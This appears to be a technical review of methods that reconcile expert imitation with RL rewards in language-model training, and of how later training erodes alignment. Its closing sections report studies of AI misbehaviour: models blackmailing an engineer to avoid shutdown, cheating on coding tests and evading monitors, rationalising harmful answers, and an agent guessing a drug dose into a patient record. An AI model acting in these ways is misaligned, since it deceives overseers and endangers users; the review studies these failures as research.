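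### Dropping updates that oppose the reward

*GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a finer test by computing the inner product of the SFT and RL gradients at each update. The method uses both gradients if the inner product is positive and only the RL gradient otherwise. In the three-answer example, the cosine between the gradients is −0.69, so the method would skip imitation. Yu and colleagues' milder correction removes only the part of the imitation gradient that opposes the RL gradient.

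In GTA (Guess-Think-Answer), the model classifies a text by guessing a label, reasoning, and then giving its final answer. The SFT loss applies only to the guess, and the RL loss applies only to the reasoning and final answer. Across three small models and four datasets, GTA beat both SFT alone and RL alone every time, but its margin over SFT ranged from 0.1 percentage points, or one news article in 1,000, to 1.3 points.

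These results don't show that the gradient rule helps, because Zeng and colleagues didn't run GTA without it. They did show that the supervised guess matters, since accuracy on film reviews fell from 61.6% to 57.4% when RL trained the guess as well. The expert's label and the accuracy reward came from the same annotations, so the two signals could not disagree about which label was right.

If noisy gradients make the sign of the inner product nearly random, the rule skips imitation on about half of the updates, regardless of which examples they contain. This is much like halving the SFT weight.

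### BRIDGE's cooperative gain

BRIDGE asks whether imitation helps the model earn more reward than RL alone would. It adds a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to the model and keeps a second copy of the main parameters for comparison. Each iteration has three updates:

1. The main parameters move along a weighted sum of the SFT and RL gradients.
2. The second copy moves along the RL gradient only.
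3. The adapter, which both copies share, moves to increase (1 − λ) × SFT objective + λ × (RL objective of the first copy − RL objective of the second).

The difference in the last step is the cooperative gain. BRIDGE measures it by scoring both copies on the same responses, which reduces the noise. The adapter then becomes part of the finished model, so it adds no extra computation when the model is in use.

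BRIDGE had the highest average score on all three models, 2.8 to 4.0 points above the strongest alternative. Without the adapter's update, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.9 to 40.3, about the same as with the fixed sum. Adding occasional SFT steps to the RL stage didn't help, so the gain doesn't come simply from seeing the examples for longer.

The size of BRIDGE's advantage over RL is less certain, because two of the five benchmarks are tiny. On Qwen2.5-3B, almost all of the advantage comes from three more correct answers on AIME 2024 and three more on AMC 2023. The difference was larger on logic puzzles, where the same model averaged 55.3% with BRIDGE and 37.0% with RL alone.

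The cooperative gain can increase because the jointly trained copy improves or because the RL-only copy gets worse, and the third update rewards the adapter in either case. BRIDGE also never rejects an expert example. The SFT gradient enters the first update with the same weight at every step, and the adapter can change only how the model responds to it.

### Gating a teacher's corrections

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response, so a verifier can grade the same text that the teacher corrects. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use this in Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation (RG-OPD). Let L_T and L_S be the log probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the whole response, and let A be its GRPO advantage. The student learns from the teacher on that response only if

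(A > 0 and L_T > L_S) or (A ≤ 0 and L_T < L_S).

The likelihood gap is the difference L_T − L_S. If a response scored above average, the rule requires the teacher to assign it a higher probability than the student does. For all other responses, the teacher's probability must be lower than the student's. Responses that fail this test contribute nothing to the loss.

With a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, RG-OPD averaged 46.94 on six benchmarks, compared with 44.02 for plain distillation. When the limit on response length rose from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, RG-OPD averaged 53.74 and plain distillation 50.90. The paper's text misstates this 2.8-point difference as 6.8, which is how much RG-OPD's own average rose with the longer limit.

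The gate can protect only the abilities the verifier checks. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the student scored 52.1 before training, 46.3 after plain distillation and 48.6 after RG-OPD.

If every response to a prompt is correct, every advantage A is zero and the second condition applies. The gate then keeps the correct responses that are less probable under the teacher than under the student, and drops those that are more probable. This is the reverse of how the rule is meant to treat successes, and it will happen more often as the student improves.

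### Why the likelihood gap is usually negative

The gate is also uneven because, over the student's own responses, the likelihood gap averages to the negative of the KL divergence between the student and the teacher, which is below zero whenever the two models differ. The student tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, and the teacher assigns much of that text a slightly lower probability.

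For a short answer, the gap can be positive or negative. In the three-answer example, A has a positive gap and makes up half of the responses. Long responses are different because small gaps add up over many tokens. The ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's must average 1 over the student's responses, since the teacher's probabilities add up to 1. If the log of that ratio follows a bell curve with mean −K, its variance must be 2K. The share of negative gaps then depends only on K, the KL divergence over the whole response.

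| KL divergence over the whole response | Share of responses with a negative gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

A divergence of 5 is only 0.005 per token in a 1,000-token response, so two quite similar models can produce a gap that is almost always negative.

RA-OPD, the method in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026), drops a correct response if its gap is negative and a wrong one if its gap is positive. The gap was negative for 94.25% of responses with one pair of models and 92.46% with another, and the filter dropped 48.63% and 68.23% of responses, respectively. Since so few gaps were positive, at least 88% of the dropped responses must have been correct in both cases. The sign of the gap therefore carries little information here, and the filter comes close to a simpler rule that learns from the teacher only on wrong responses.

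Even so, the filter raised the mathematics average from 40.7 to 45.9 for a 4-billion-parameter student, from 44.3 to 49.4 for an 8-billion-parameter one, and from 64.4 to 69.3 for a student from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Leaving correct responses alone may be useful in itself, because correcting them can remove a method that works for the student.

The dropped responses were still useful for training. When Gan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter student only on responses that the filter would have rejected, its average rose from 26.3 to 43.4, less than one point below plain distillation on all responses. Most of the teacher guidance that the filter treats as misleading was therefore helpful, though the guidance it keeps was better.

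One way to correct the negative tilt is to compare gaps among responses to the same prompt, so that a correct response needs only a higher gap than the wrong ones. An earlier method, Uni-OPD, does this, but the correction was not enough by itself to match RA-OPD. In the same experiments, Uni-OPD reached 45.2 with the 8-billion-parameter student and took more than three times as long to train, because it samples several responses per prompt.

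### Token gates and soft weights

*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* objects that RG-OPD, which filters whole responses, discards good corrections along with bad ones. Its own method, OPDVR, filters the corrections token by token. When a response is correct, OPDVR keeps the corrections that make the student's tokens more likely and sets the others to zero. When a response is wrong, it keeps only the corrections that make those tokens less likely.

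R²-OPD, the method that Xu and colleagues based on their covariance result, keeps every correction and changes only its weight, because one response's outcome is weak evidence about any single token. The weight on a correction is

σ(β × z × a / m),

where a is the teacher's log probability for the token minus the student's, m is the median size of a in the response, and z is +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The method then rescales the weights so that the total size of the corrections in each response stays the same.

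Xu and colleagues set β to 0.001, which is small but still affects how large corrections are weighted. A correction of median size gets only 1.001 times as much weight when it agrees with the outcome as when it conflicts, but a correction 2,000 times the median gets 7.4 times as much. The median is probably tiny because both models are nearly certain of most tokens. In practice, the share of the total correction that conflicted with the outcome fell from about 53% to 28%.

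The table gives averages on seven mathematics benchmarks, with the same teacher for both students.

| Training | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Distillation and GRPO, summed | 43.8 | 49.6 |
| OPDVR | 45.0 | 49.8 |
| R²-OPD | 46.2 | 50.8 |

R²-OPD gained 3.5 and 2.4 points over plain distillation. The summed objective also improved on distillation alone, whereas Chen and colleagues' sum of SFT and RL did not improve on RL alone. The baselines differ, but on-policy corrections also avoid the sudden change of style that expert text brings.

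R²-OPD's advantage over OPDVR may not come from its softness. As β grows, R²-OPD becomes a hard token gate with the same rescaling. This stronger filtering brought no consistent benefit but did little harm in single runs with the smaller student, where β values of 1 or more scored about 45.5 to 46.5, compared with 46.7 for the default.

Xu and colleagues also tested how much the reward contributes by shuffling the outcomes among the responses in each batch, so that a correct response often got the label of a wrong one. The average score on three benchmarks fell by 1.7 points but stayed about 1.5 points above plain distillation, so nearly half of the improvement on those benchmarks didn't depend on which responses were correct. This comparison rests on one run with shuffled outcomes, but it suggests that some of the gain comes from changing the relative sizes of the corrections.

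### Checking the teacher on each prompt

All of these gates evaluate a teacher using the student's responses. In *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), the AllSpark Team instead has the teacher attempt each prompt three times. If a verifier accepts at least two of the answers, the student learns from the teacher on that prompt. Otherwise, the student learns from the verifier's reward through GRPO. A teacher with an 80% chance of solving a problem passes this check 90% of the time, and one with a 30% chance passes 22% of the time.

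The teacher's confidence would have been a poor substitute for the check, because on prompts that the teacher usually failed, its most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time in code and 61% in mathematics. With the check, students did better than with plain distillation in all six combinations of two model sizes and three subjects. Generating the extra answers adds little time, because the teacher's processors are mostly idle while the student generates text.

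Prompt-level checks avoid the negative tilt because they don't use the likelihood gap. But they test whether the teacher can solve the problem, not whether the student can use the teacher's method. In the earlier two-route example, the teacher would pass 99% of the time, even though copying its choice of route could make the student solve fewer problems.

### When the reward is wrong

The gates, GTA's gradient test and the prompt-level check all follow the reward when it conflicts with the expert, which works well if the verifier is accurate. Suppose the verifier is right about 99% of pairs of responses and the expert about 90%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the verifier is right 92% of the time, so dropping the expert's guidance is usually correct. With the weaker reward model considered earlier, the expert was right in 78% of the disagreements, so always following the reward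 would usually be wrong in those cases.

The main criticism of these rules is that they also discard the evidence of the reward's mistakes. In the earlier file-deletion example, the careful expert favours A, which asks the user to confirm, but the automatic tests accept only B, which deletes at once. RA-OPD would treat the model's responses as follows:

- A fails the tests, but the expert favours it, so the filter drops the response.
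- B passes the tests, but the expert disfavours it, so the filter drops the response.
- C fails the tests and the expert disfavours it, so the filter keeps the response.

The model learns to write C less often, and the probability it loses goes to A and B. The expert's preference for A over B has no effect on training. OPDVR gives the same result, and R²-OPD reduces the weight on the corrections to A and B. If the developers add RL, as some of these methods allow, the measured reward rises as the model deletes more files without asking. The filter would make the same decisions if A were a wrong answer.

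CHORD-φ doesn't have this weakness. The model gives A a probability of 0.5, so the expert's example of A gets the largest possible token weight. The RL loss still favours B, but the example remains in training. The version of CHORD that ties μ to the mean reward would phase out the example, because a model that exploits the tests soon earns a high reward.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Chen and colleagues tested BRIDGE with an unreliable verifier by randomly flipping rewards between right and wrong. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-3B on the five mathematics benchmarks.

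| Rewards flipped | BRIDGE | RL alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0 | 32.2 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 32.9 | 13.9 |

They explain the result with a short calculation. If a reward flips with probability p, its expected value is (1 − 2p) times the true reward, plus p. The added p is the same for both copies of the model, so it cancels in the cooperative gain. The measured gain is therefore the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is 60% of its size at p = 0.2. The measured gain keeps its sign until half of the rewards are wrong.

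This argument works because random flips affect every kind of response equally. In the file-deletion example, suppose only A is really acceptable. Moving from the model's policy to the expert's then raises the true reward by 0.2. If 20% of verdicts flip at random, the measured gain is still 0.12. But the actual tests always reject A and accept B, so the same move lowers the measured reward by 0.1. This systematic error makes the measured gain negative, and BRIDGE's adapter would then work against the expert.

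The experiment also doesn't show that the cooperative gain makes BRIDGE robust. Random flips do great damage to GRPO. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, the model should learn nothing from it, but with 20% flips at least one of them earns a reward 83% of the time. BRIDGE also learns from the expert's examples, and the reward can't turn this imitation off. SFT alone, which uses no rewards, scored 27.9 on the same benchmarks, twice the score of RL with 20% flips. Chen and colleagues don't report how the fixed sum performs with noisy rewards, so the unconditional imitation it shares with BRIDGE may account for much of BRIDGE's advantage. A method that gave the reward full control over the examples would not have this protection.

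Two of the distillation experiments above come closer to simulating a systematic error. Training only on the responses that RA-OPD rejects is almost the same as running RA-OPD with every verdict reversed, and it scored 0.9 points lower than plain distillation. Xu and colleagues reversed the verdicts in R²-OPD directly, and the average across their three benchmarks fell 3.8 points below the full method's but less than one point below plain distillation's. Both students still had a capable teacher whose corrections were mostly useful, whichever ones the rule favoured.

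Those averages cover many kinds of mathematics problem, and the verdict was wrong on all of them. A verifier that is wrong about only one habit, such as asking before deleting files, would remove the expert's guidance on that habit and leave the rest of the training intact. The benchmark average might not change, particularly if the benchmark uses the same verifier.

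## What the conflict does to the alignment of the finished model

When expert examples and rewards conflict, imitating the expert can keep a model from exploiting a flawed reward, but RL can also undo what the examples taught. If training with a faulty verifier removes one good habit, the model no longer behaves as its makers intend, which researchers call a failure of alignment.

### How training over-optimises a reward

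Reward over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising after quality has stopped improving, can happen even if the reward model is right about most responses. RL makes high-scoring responses more common, including ones that the reward model overrates.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, trace the problem to gaps in the preference data. In their example, a good, a fair and a bad answer have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data consist of a single comparison, in which a person preferred the good answer to the fair one. A reward model fitted to this comparison could give the bad answer any score.

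Suppose the reward model scores the good and fair answers correctly but gives the bad one 1.2. Before RL, the model writes the three answers with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The table shows the best policy for this reward model under the usual KL penalty.

| β | Probability of the bad answer | Mean measured reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
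| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 0.08 |

At first the true reward rises a little, because the good answer gains probability from the fair one. Then the bad answer takes over and the true reward collapses, while the measured reward keeps rising. Developers who track only the measured reward would not notice the problem.

RL raised the score from Wiliński and colleagues' frozen classifier by making responses much longer, but the model's win rate fell.

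### Training against the worst plausible reward

Many different rewards can fit the same preference data about equally well. Liu and colleagues judge a policy by the one that is least favourable to it. They give each policy π the score

min over r of { η × [ average r under π − average r under the baseline − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L(r) },

and look for the policy with the highest score. L(r) measures how badly the reward r predicts people's choices. The minimum works like an opponent who picks a reward that makes the policy look bad, but who pays for contradicting the data. A larger η lets the opponent contradict the data more.

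The baseline is a policy whose responses the data cover. It is needed because preference data determine only the differences between rewards, so without it the opponent could lower every reward by the same amount and fit the data just as well.

Finding a new worst reward for every policy would be impractical, but the problem simplifies in four steps.

1. Under certain conditions on the set of possible rewards, the maximum and minimum can change places. The opponent then picks a reward first, and the policy responds to it.
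2. For a fixed reward, the best response is the known solution of the KL-penalised problem, which we can call π_r. Its value is β log Z(x). The remaining task is to find the reward that minimises η × [ β log Z(x) − average r under the baseline ] + L(r).
3. The known solution also allows us to replace r by β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The two copies of β log Z(x) in the bracket cancel. L(r) depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so log Z(x) drops out there too, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.
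4. The term with π_ref does not depend on the policy in training, so it can go as well.

The result is

loss = DPO loss + ηβ × average of −log π(y | x) over the baseline's responses.

The second term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

Step 2 shows why imitation steers the model away from responses that neither the comparisons nor the baseline support. Raising the reward of any response increases Z(x), so minimization keeps the rewards of those unsupported responses low. In the example, the DPO loss alone is lowest for any policy that sometimes writes the good answer and never writes the fair one, even if it writes the bad answer half the time. With an SFT loss on the good answer added, the only optimal policy writes the good answer every time.

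MIRD also starts from uncertainty about the reward, but it keeps many rewards in play instead of preparing for the least favourable one.

### What the data must cover

Liu and colleagues prove that RPO's policy falls short of any policy the data cover by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons in the data.

Coverage means that any candidate reward that is nearly accurate on the comparisons in the data is also nearly accurate about how much better the comparison policy is than the baseline. More precisely, the reward's error about this difference, divided by its typical error on the comparisons in the data, must stay below one finite bound for all candidate rewards.

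The data have to cover good behaviour, but not every possible mistake. In the three-answer example, they cover a policy that always writes the good answer, so the lack of comparisons with the bad answer does no harm.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that people's choices follow from it in the usual way. Its guarantee therefore covers errors caused by too little data, but not those caused by biased data. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, the "true" reward in the theorem includes that preference.

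The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. With rewards between 0 and 5 and 60,000 comparisons, it exceeds 50 even with perfect coverage, although no policy can fall short by more than 5. The theorem gives a reason to expect imitation to help, but doesn't guarantee that it will help a particular model.

### What the experiments found

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used the preferred response from each pair in the data as the baseline's responses.

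| | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|
| First model, MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| First model, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Second model, MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Second model, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 15.4% | 15.5% |

The improvements are small but all in the same direction. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses on 150 prompts per model, it preferred RPO's in 56% of cases for one model and 54% for the other. With so few prompts, chance alone could produce either result.

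Liu and colleagues report that DPO made the preferred responses in the data much less probable, and that RPO largely prevented this. They present this as evidence that RPO reduces over-optimisation, but RPO's SFT loss is designed to raise the probability of those responses. A more convincing test would track the measured reward and human judgments through training to see whether they diverge later under RPO than under DPO. The imitation signal came from the same annotations as the preferences, so it couldn't correct the annotators' mistakes.

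BRIDGE, which imitates separate expert examples throughout training, was far more robust than RL alone when Chen and colleagues flipped some of a verifier's verdicts. But those errors were random, and neither experiment tested whether expert examples protect a model from a systematically flawed reward.

### Situations the examples do not cover

An SFT loss directly constrains the model only on prompts like those in the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's safety training. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The scenarios gave the model tools and let it act alone, whereas nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chat.

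Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety rewards might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, other training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. They favour the last, partly because the behaviour became less common during RL. Adding tool definitions to the safety training also reduced the behaviour substantially, even though the tools were no use for the requests.

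Training on examples that resemble a situation is not always enough to make a model behave well in it. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant gave advice, did at least as well, although it resembled the test much less. These are a developer's results on its own models, and most of them come from SFT without later RL.

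Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap in other companies' models. Plaut gave 19 open-weight models 144 tasks that required simulated tools. One of the two evaluators scored all the models between 1.2 and 1.8 on a safety scale from 0 to 3. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without giving the amount. One model guessed 1,500 mg and entered it in the patient's record. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it little practice with legitimate requests that omit important details.

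### RL after deliberately wrong examples

Even where examples cover a situation, later RL can overwrite what the model learned from them. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, deliberately taught the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B wrong mathematics and then trained it with a correct verifier. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions.

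To make the errors realistic, the researchers first sorted 601 of the model's own wrong solutions into six types, such as arithmetic slips, invented numbers and forgotten steps. A program then inserted one such error into a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. For example, in a problem about a class of 18 students, multiplying instead of dividing gives 72.

Misra and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 100% of the solutions in the training data. They varied the type of error, whether it was in the first or the last equation, and whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong. Including one set of correct solutions, this gave 361 versions of the data. They fine-tuned a model on each and then ran GRPO on the original problems. The table gives the share of test problems solved at least once in two attempts.

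| Examples used in SFT | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that are all corrupted (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight wrong sums | – | 69.3% |
| None | – | 35.0% |

The worst of the 361 models solved almost no problems after SFT, but after RL no model scored more than 1.83 points below the one that had started from correct solutions.

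The best results came from the eight wrong sums, which contained hardly any mathematics. Each was a three-line solution to a problem such as 655 + 115, with 26 as the answer. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to lay out a solution and RL taught it how to reason. They suggest that training on thousands of full solutions may have tied the model to one style and limited how much RL could explore.

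They also found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy after SFT and its accuracy after RL. This finding adds little, because nearly all the models scored close to 60% after RL. With 1,319 test problems, most of the remaining differences could be sampling error.

Conditions for unlearning were favourable because the verifier was accurate and checked what the examples had got wrong, on problems from the same collection. But it checked only final answers, and a third of the corrupted versions paired wrong steps with the right answer. The accuracy scores don't measure how many wrong steps remained after RL.

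### Abilities that RL brings back

Correct examples can also harm a model, and RL can repair some of the damage. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test, to check whether the model had learned arithmetic or only the training rule.

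Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. RL recovered part of the loss, but only if SFT had stopped when the model was solving roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the training rule. Outside that range, nearly all attempts failed or nearly all succeeded, so the rewards varied too little for RL to learn much from them. Even within the range, RL rarely raised accuracy under the new rule above its early peak.

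Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned two Qwen models on long reasoning examples and ran RL on mathematics problems. They also tested abilities that neither stage was meant to teach. The early checkpoint in the table is the one with the best average on these tests.

| | Early in SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| 7B model, truthfulness | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
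| 7B model, following instructions | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| 3B model, safety | 65.9 | 59.6 | 62.5 |
| 3B model, truthfulness | 59.9 | 49.4 | 52.9 |
| 3B model, following instructions | 54.2 | 47.3 | 48.4 |

The fall looks somewhat larger than it was because the early checkpoint was chosen for its high scores. Safety and truthfulness still partly recovered during RL, although the reward measured neither, but the ability to follow instructions hardly recovered. Jin and colleagues suggest that RL helps because it rewards any correct solution, whereas SFT penalises every solution except the expert's. That could explain the recovery in the card game, which often has several correct answers, but it's less clear why rewarding any correct solution would make a model safer.

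### Lessons that the reward does not measure

RL removed the wrong mathematics because wrong answers earned less reward. It would remove a good lesson in the same way if following that lesson earned less. The known solution of the KL-penalised problem makes this precise. For any two responses to a prompt,

ratio of their probabilities after RL = ratio before RL × exp( difference in reward / β ).

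If a polite correct answer and a curt one earn the same reward, RL does not change their relative probability. Politeness learned from expert examples would then persist among correct answers, at least at the exact optimum. If polite answers earn less reward for an unrelated reason, such as hitting a length limit more often, RL makes them rarer.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a general version of this result. Let s be any quality of a response, such as its safety. On a prompt used in training, RL changes the average of s by

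Cov( s, exp(r/β) ) / average of exp(r/β),

where the covariance and the average are over the responses of the reference policy. Cho and colleagues state this as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their own algebra shows that it is exact. If safety and reward are independent, the average safety stays the same.

Honesty often fails this condition. Suppose expert examples have taught a model to say "I don't know" 90% of the time on a type of question where its guesses are right one time in five. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing earns 0.2 on average and declining earns nothing. At the optimum, the model guesses 45% of the time when β = 0.1 and 86% of the time when β = 0.05. Beam's reward reduced this problem by giving 0.5 for declining to answer.

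Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this loss of honesty. They ran RL on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems that all had answers, so "I don't know" never earned a reward. They then told the models that they could reply "I don't know" and tested them on problems with no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply on 30% of unanswerable word problems before RL and on 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after RL.

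Shi and colleagues reversed the loss by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for declining those. The same Qwen model then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary RL. A 1.5-billion-parameter model changed little when 10% of the problems were unanswerable and needed 30%.

The training also seemed to carry over from mathematics to factual questions, since the Qwen model declined 99% of the unanswerable ones. But the factual test contained no answerable questions, so the model may have become too ready to decline. The models' original willingness to say "I don't know" came from the companies that built them, and the experiment can't show how much of it those companies had taught by example.

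### Safety after training for other goals

Cho and colleagues also tested whether RL on mathematics and code makes models less safe. They sent harmful requests from five collections to models before and after fine-tuning. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points after RL and rose by 25 points after SFT on reasoning examples.

RL reduced harmful responses on average, but increased them in some cases. In the closest comparison between RL and SFT, all the models were trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested on the largest collection, which has 1,000 requests. The original model gave harmful responses to 9.9% of the requests, the RL model to 15.7%, and two SFT models to 27.5% and 50.3%. On the other four collections, RL made little difference to this model. Much of the average improvement came from a specialised mathematics model that had responded harmfully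 to 63% of the 1,000 requests before RL.

RL therefore damaged safety less than imitation did, but it didn't always leave it intact. The covariance formula can't predict these changes because it applies only to the prompts used in RL, which didn't include harmful requests. RL changes the responses to other prompts because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts.

Plaut tested persistence more directly by training four models for safety and then for helpfulness on tasks with tools. He measured how much of the safety gain survived as

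(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone).

The later training stage doesn't always override the earlier one. When safety training came first, helpfulness training left most of the safety gain in place, with an average of 0.84 on a scale where 0 means it removed the whole gain and 1 means it removed none. In the reverse order, safety training removed nearly all of the gain in helpfulness.

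In Plaut's training data, the scores for safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated, so training for helpfulness did little to make the model less safe. That may explain why the effects of safety training lasted, though Plaut allows that the helpfulness training may have been too weak to undo them for some other reason. Both stages used DPO on fixed pairs of responses, so the result may not hold for safety taught by expert examples, or for RL on a model's own attempts.

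### When the reward opposes the examples

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran the most direct test. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The last two are easy to measure because the original model has no such preferences. They trained the model first on documents about the rules, then with SFT on examples of following them, and then with RL on a judge's scores. A further round of RL rewarded the model for breaking a rule.

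In one version, the reward favoured answering harmful requests when they were rewritten as mathematics problems and refusing them in plain form. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests, up from 8%. Models trained on the constitution reached 60%, but after 120 steps they had nearly caught up with the original. Continuing to reward the constitution on other prompts kept the figure to 65%. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm changed just as slowly, so that rule doesn't explain the delay.

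The constitution still affected how the models reasoned, but it no longer prevented harmful answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The same was true of 34% of the original model's harmful answers.

In the other version, the reward came from coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. Khursheed and colleagues then measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution could not pass. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. On another set, automated monitors caught fewer of these models' cheats than of the original model's.

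The effects of training on the constitution lasted better in behaviour that the reward did not target. On short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting grateful phrases, the models trained on the constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model. Training on disguised requests made the original model lie more but barely changed how much the constitution-trained models lied. These models also mostly kept their preference for certain cheeses.

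Some trained behaviors weakened even when the reward didn't oppose them. The preference for America often eroded regardless of what the later RL rewarded, and ordinary RL on fixing software bugs made one of the models lie more. The bug-fixing result comes close to testing whether honesty survives RL when the reward doesn't depend on it, but that model had learned honesty partly through RL. None of these experiments taught honesty or safety through examples alone and then measured how much remained after RL with a reward that neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

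Results from other studies differ on how well such training lasts. Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from training on constitutional documents persisted through RL. Khursheed and colleagues note that this RL rewarded harmless behaviour. They also cite a study in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later RL, and another in which a small amount of conflicting data erased the effects of earlier alignment training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that rewarding wrong answers in a narrow field led to broader misbehaviour, though less so in models with safety training than in models trained only to be helpful.

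Developers could try to preserve what a model learned earlier by continuing to train it on the same data. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tested this with simulated learners much simpler than language models. The learners first learned rules of conduct from humans, then entered an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. In one group that stopped training on the earlier data, the probability of breaking a rule rose from below 0.7% to 99.9%. Learners that continued training on all the earlier data kept the conduct they had learned.

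The same approach did not reduce cheating on code in gpt-oss-20b. In one experiment, questions about the constitution made up about a quarter of the training, and the models cheated as much as before. Those questions were single conversational exchanges, while the cheating happened in long coding tasks. The mismatch resembles the gap Anthropic found between chat and tool use. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that questions set in similar coding tasks might work better, but did not test this.
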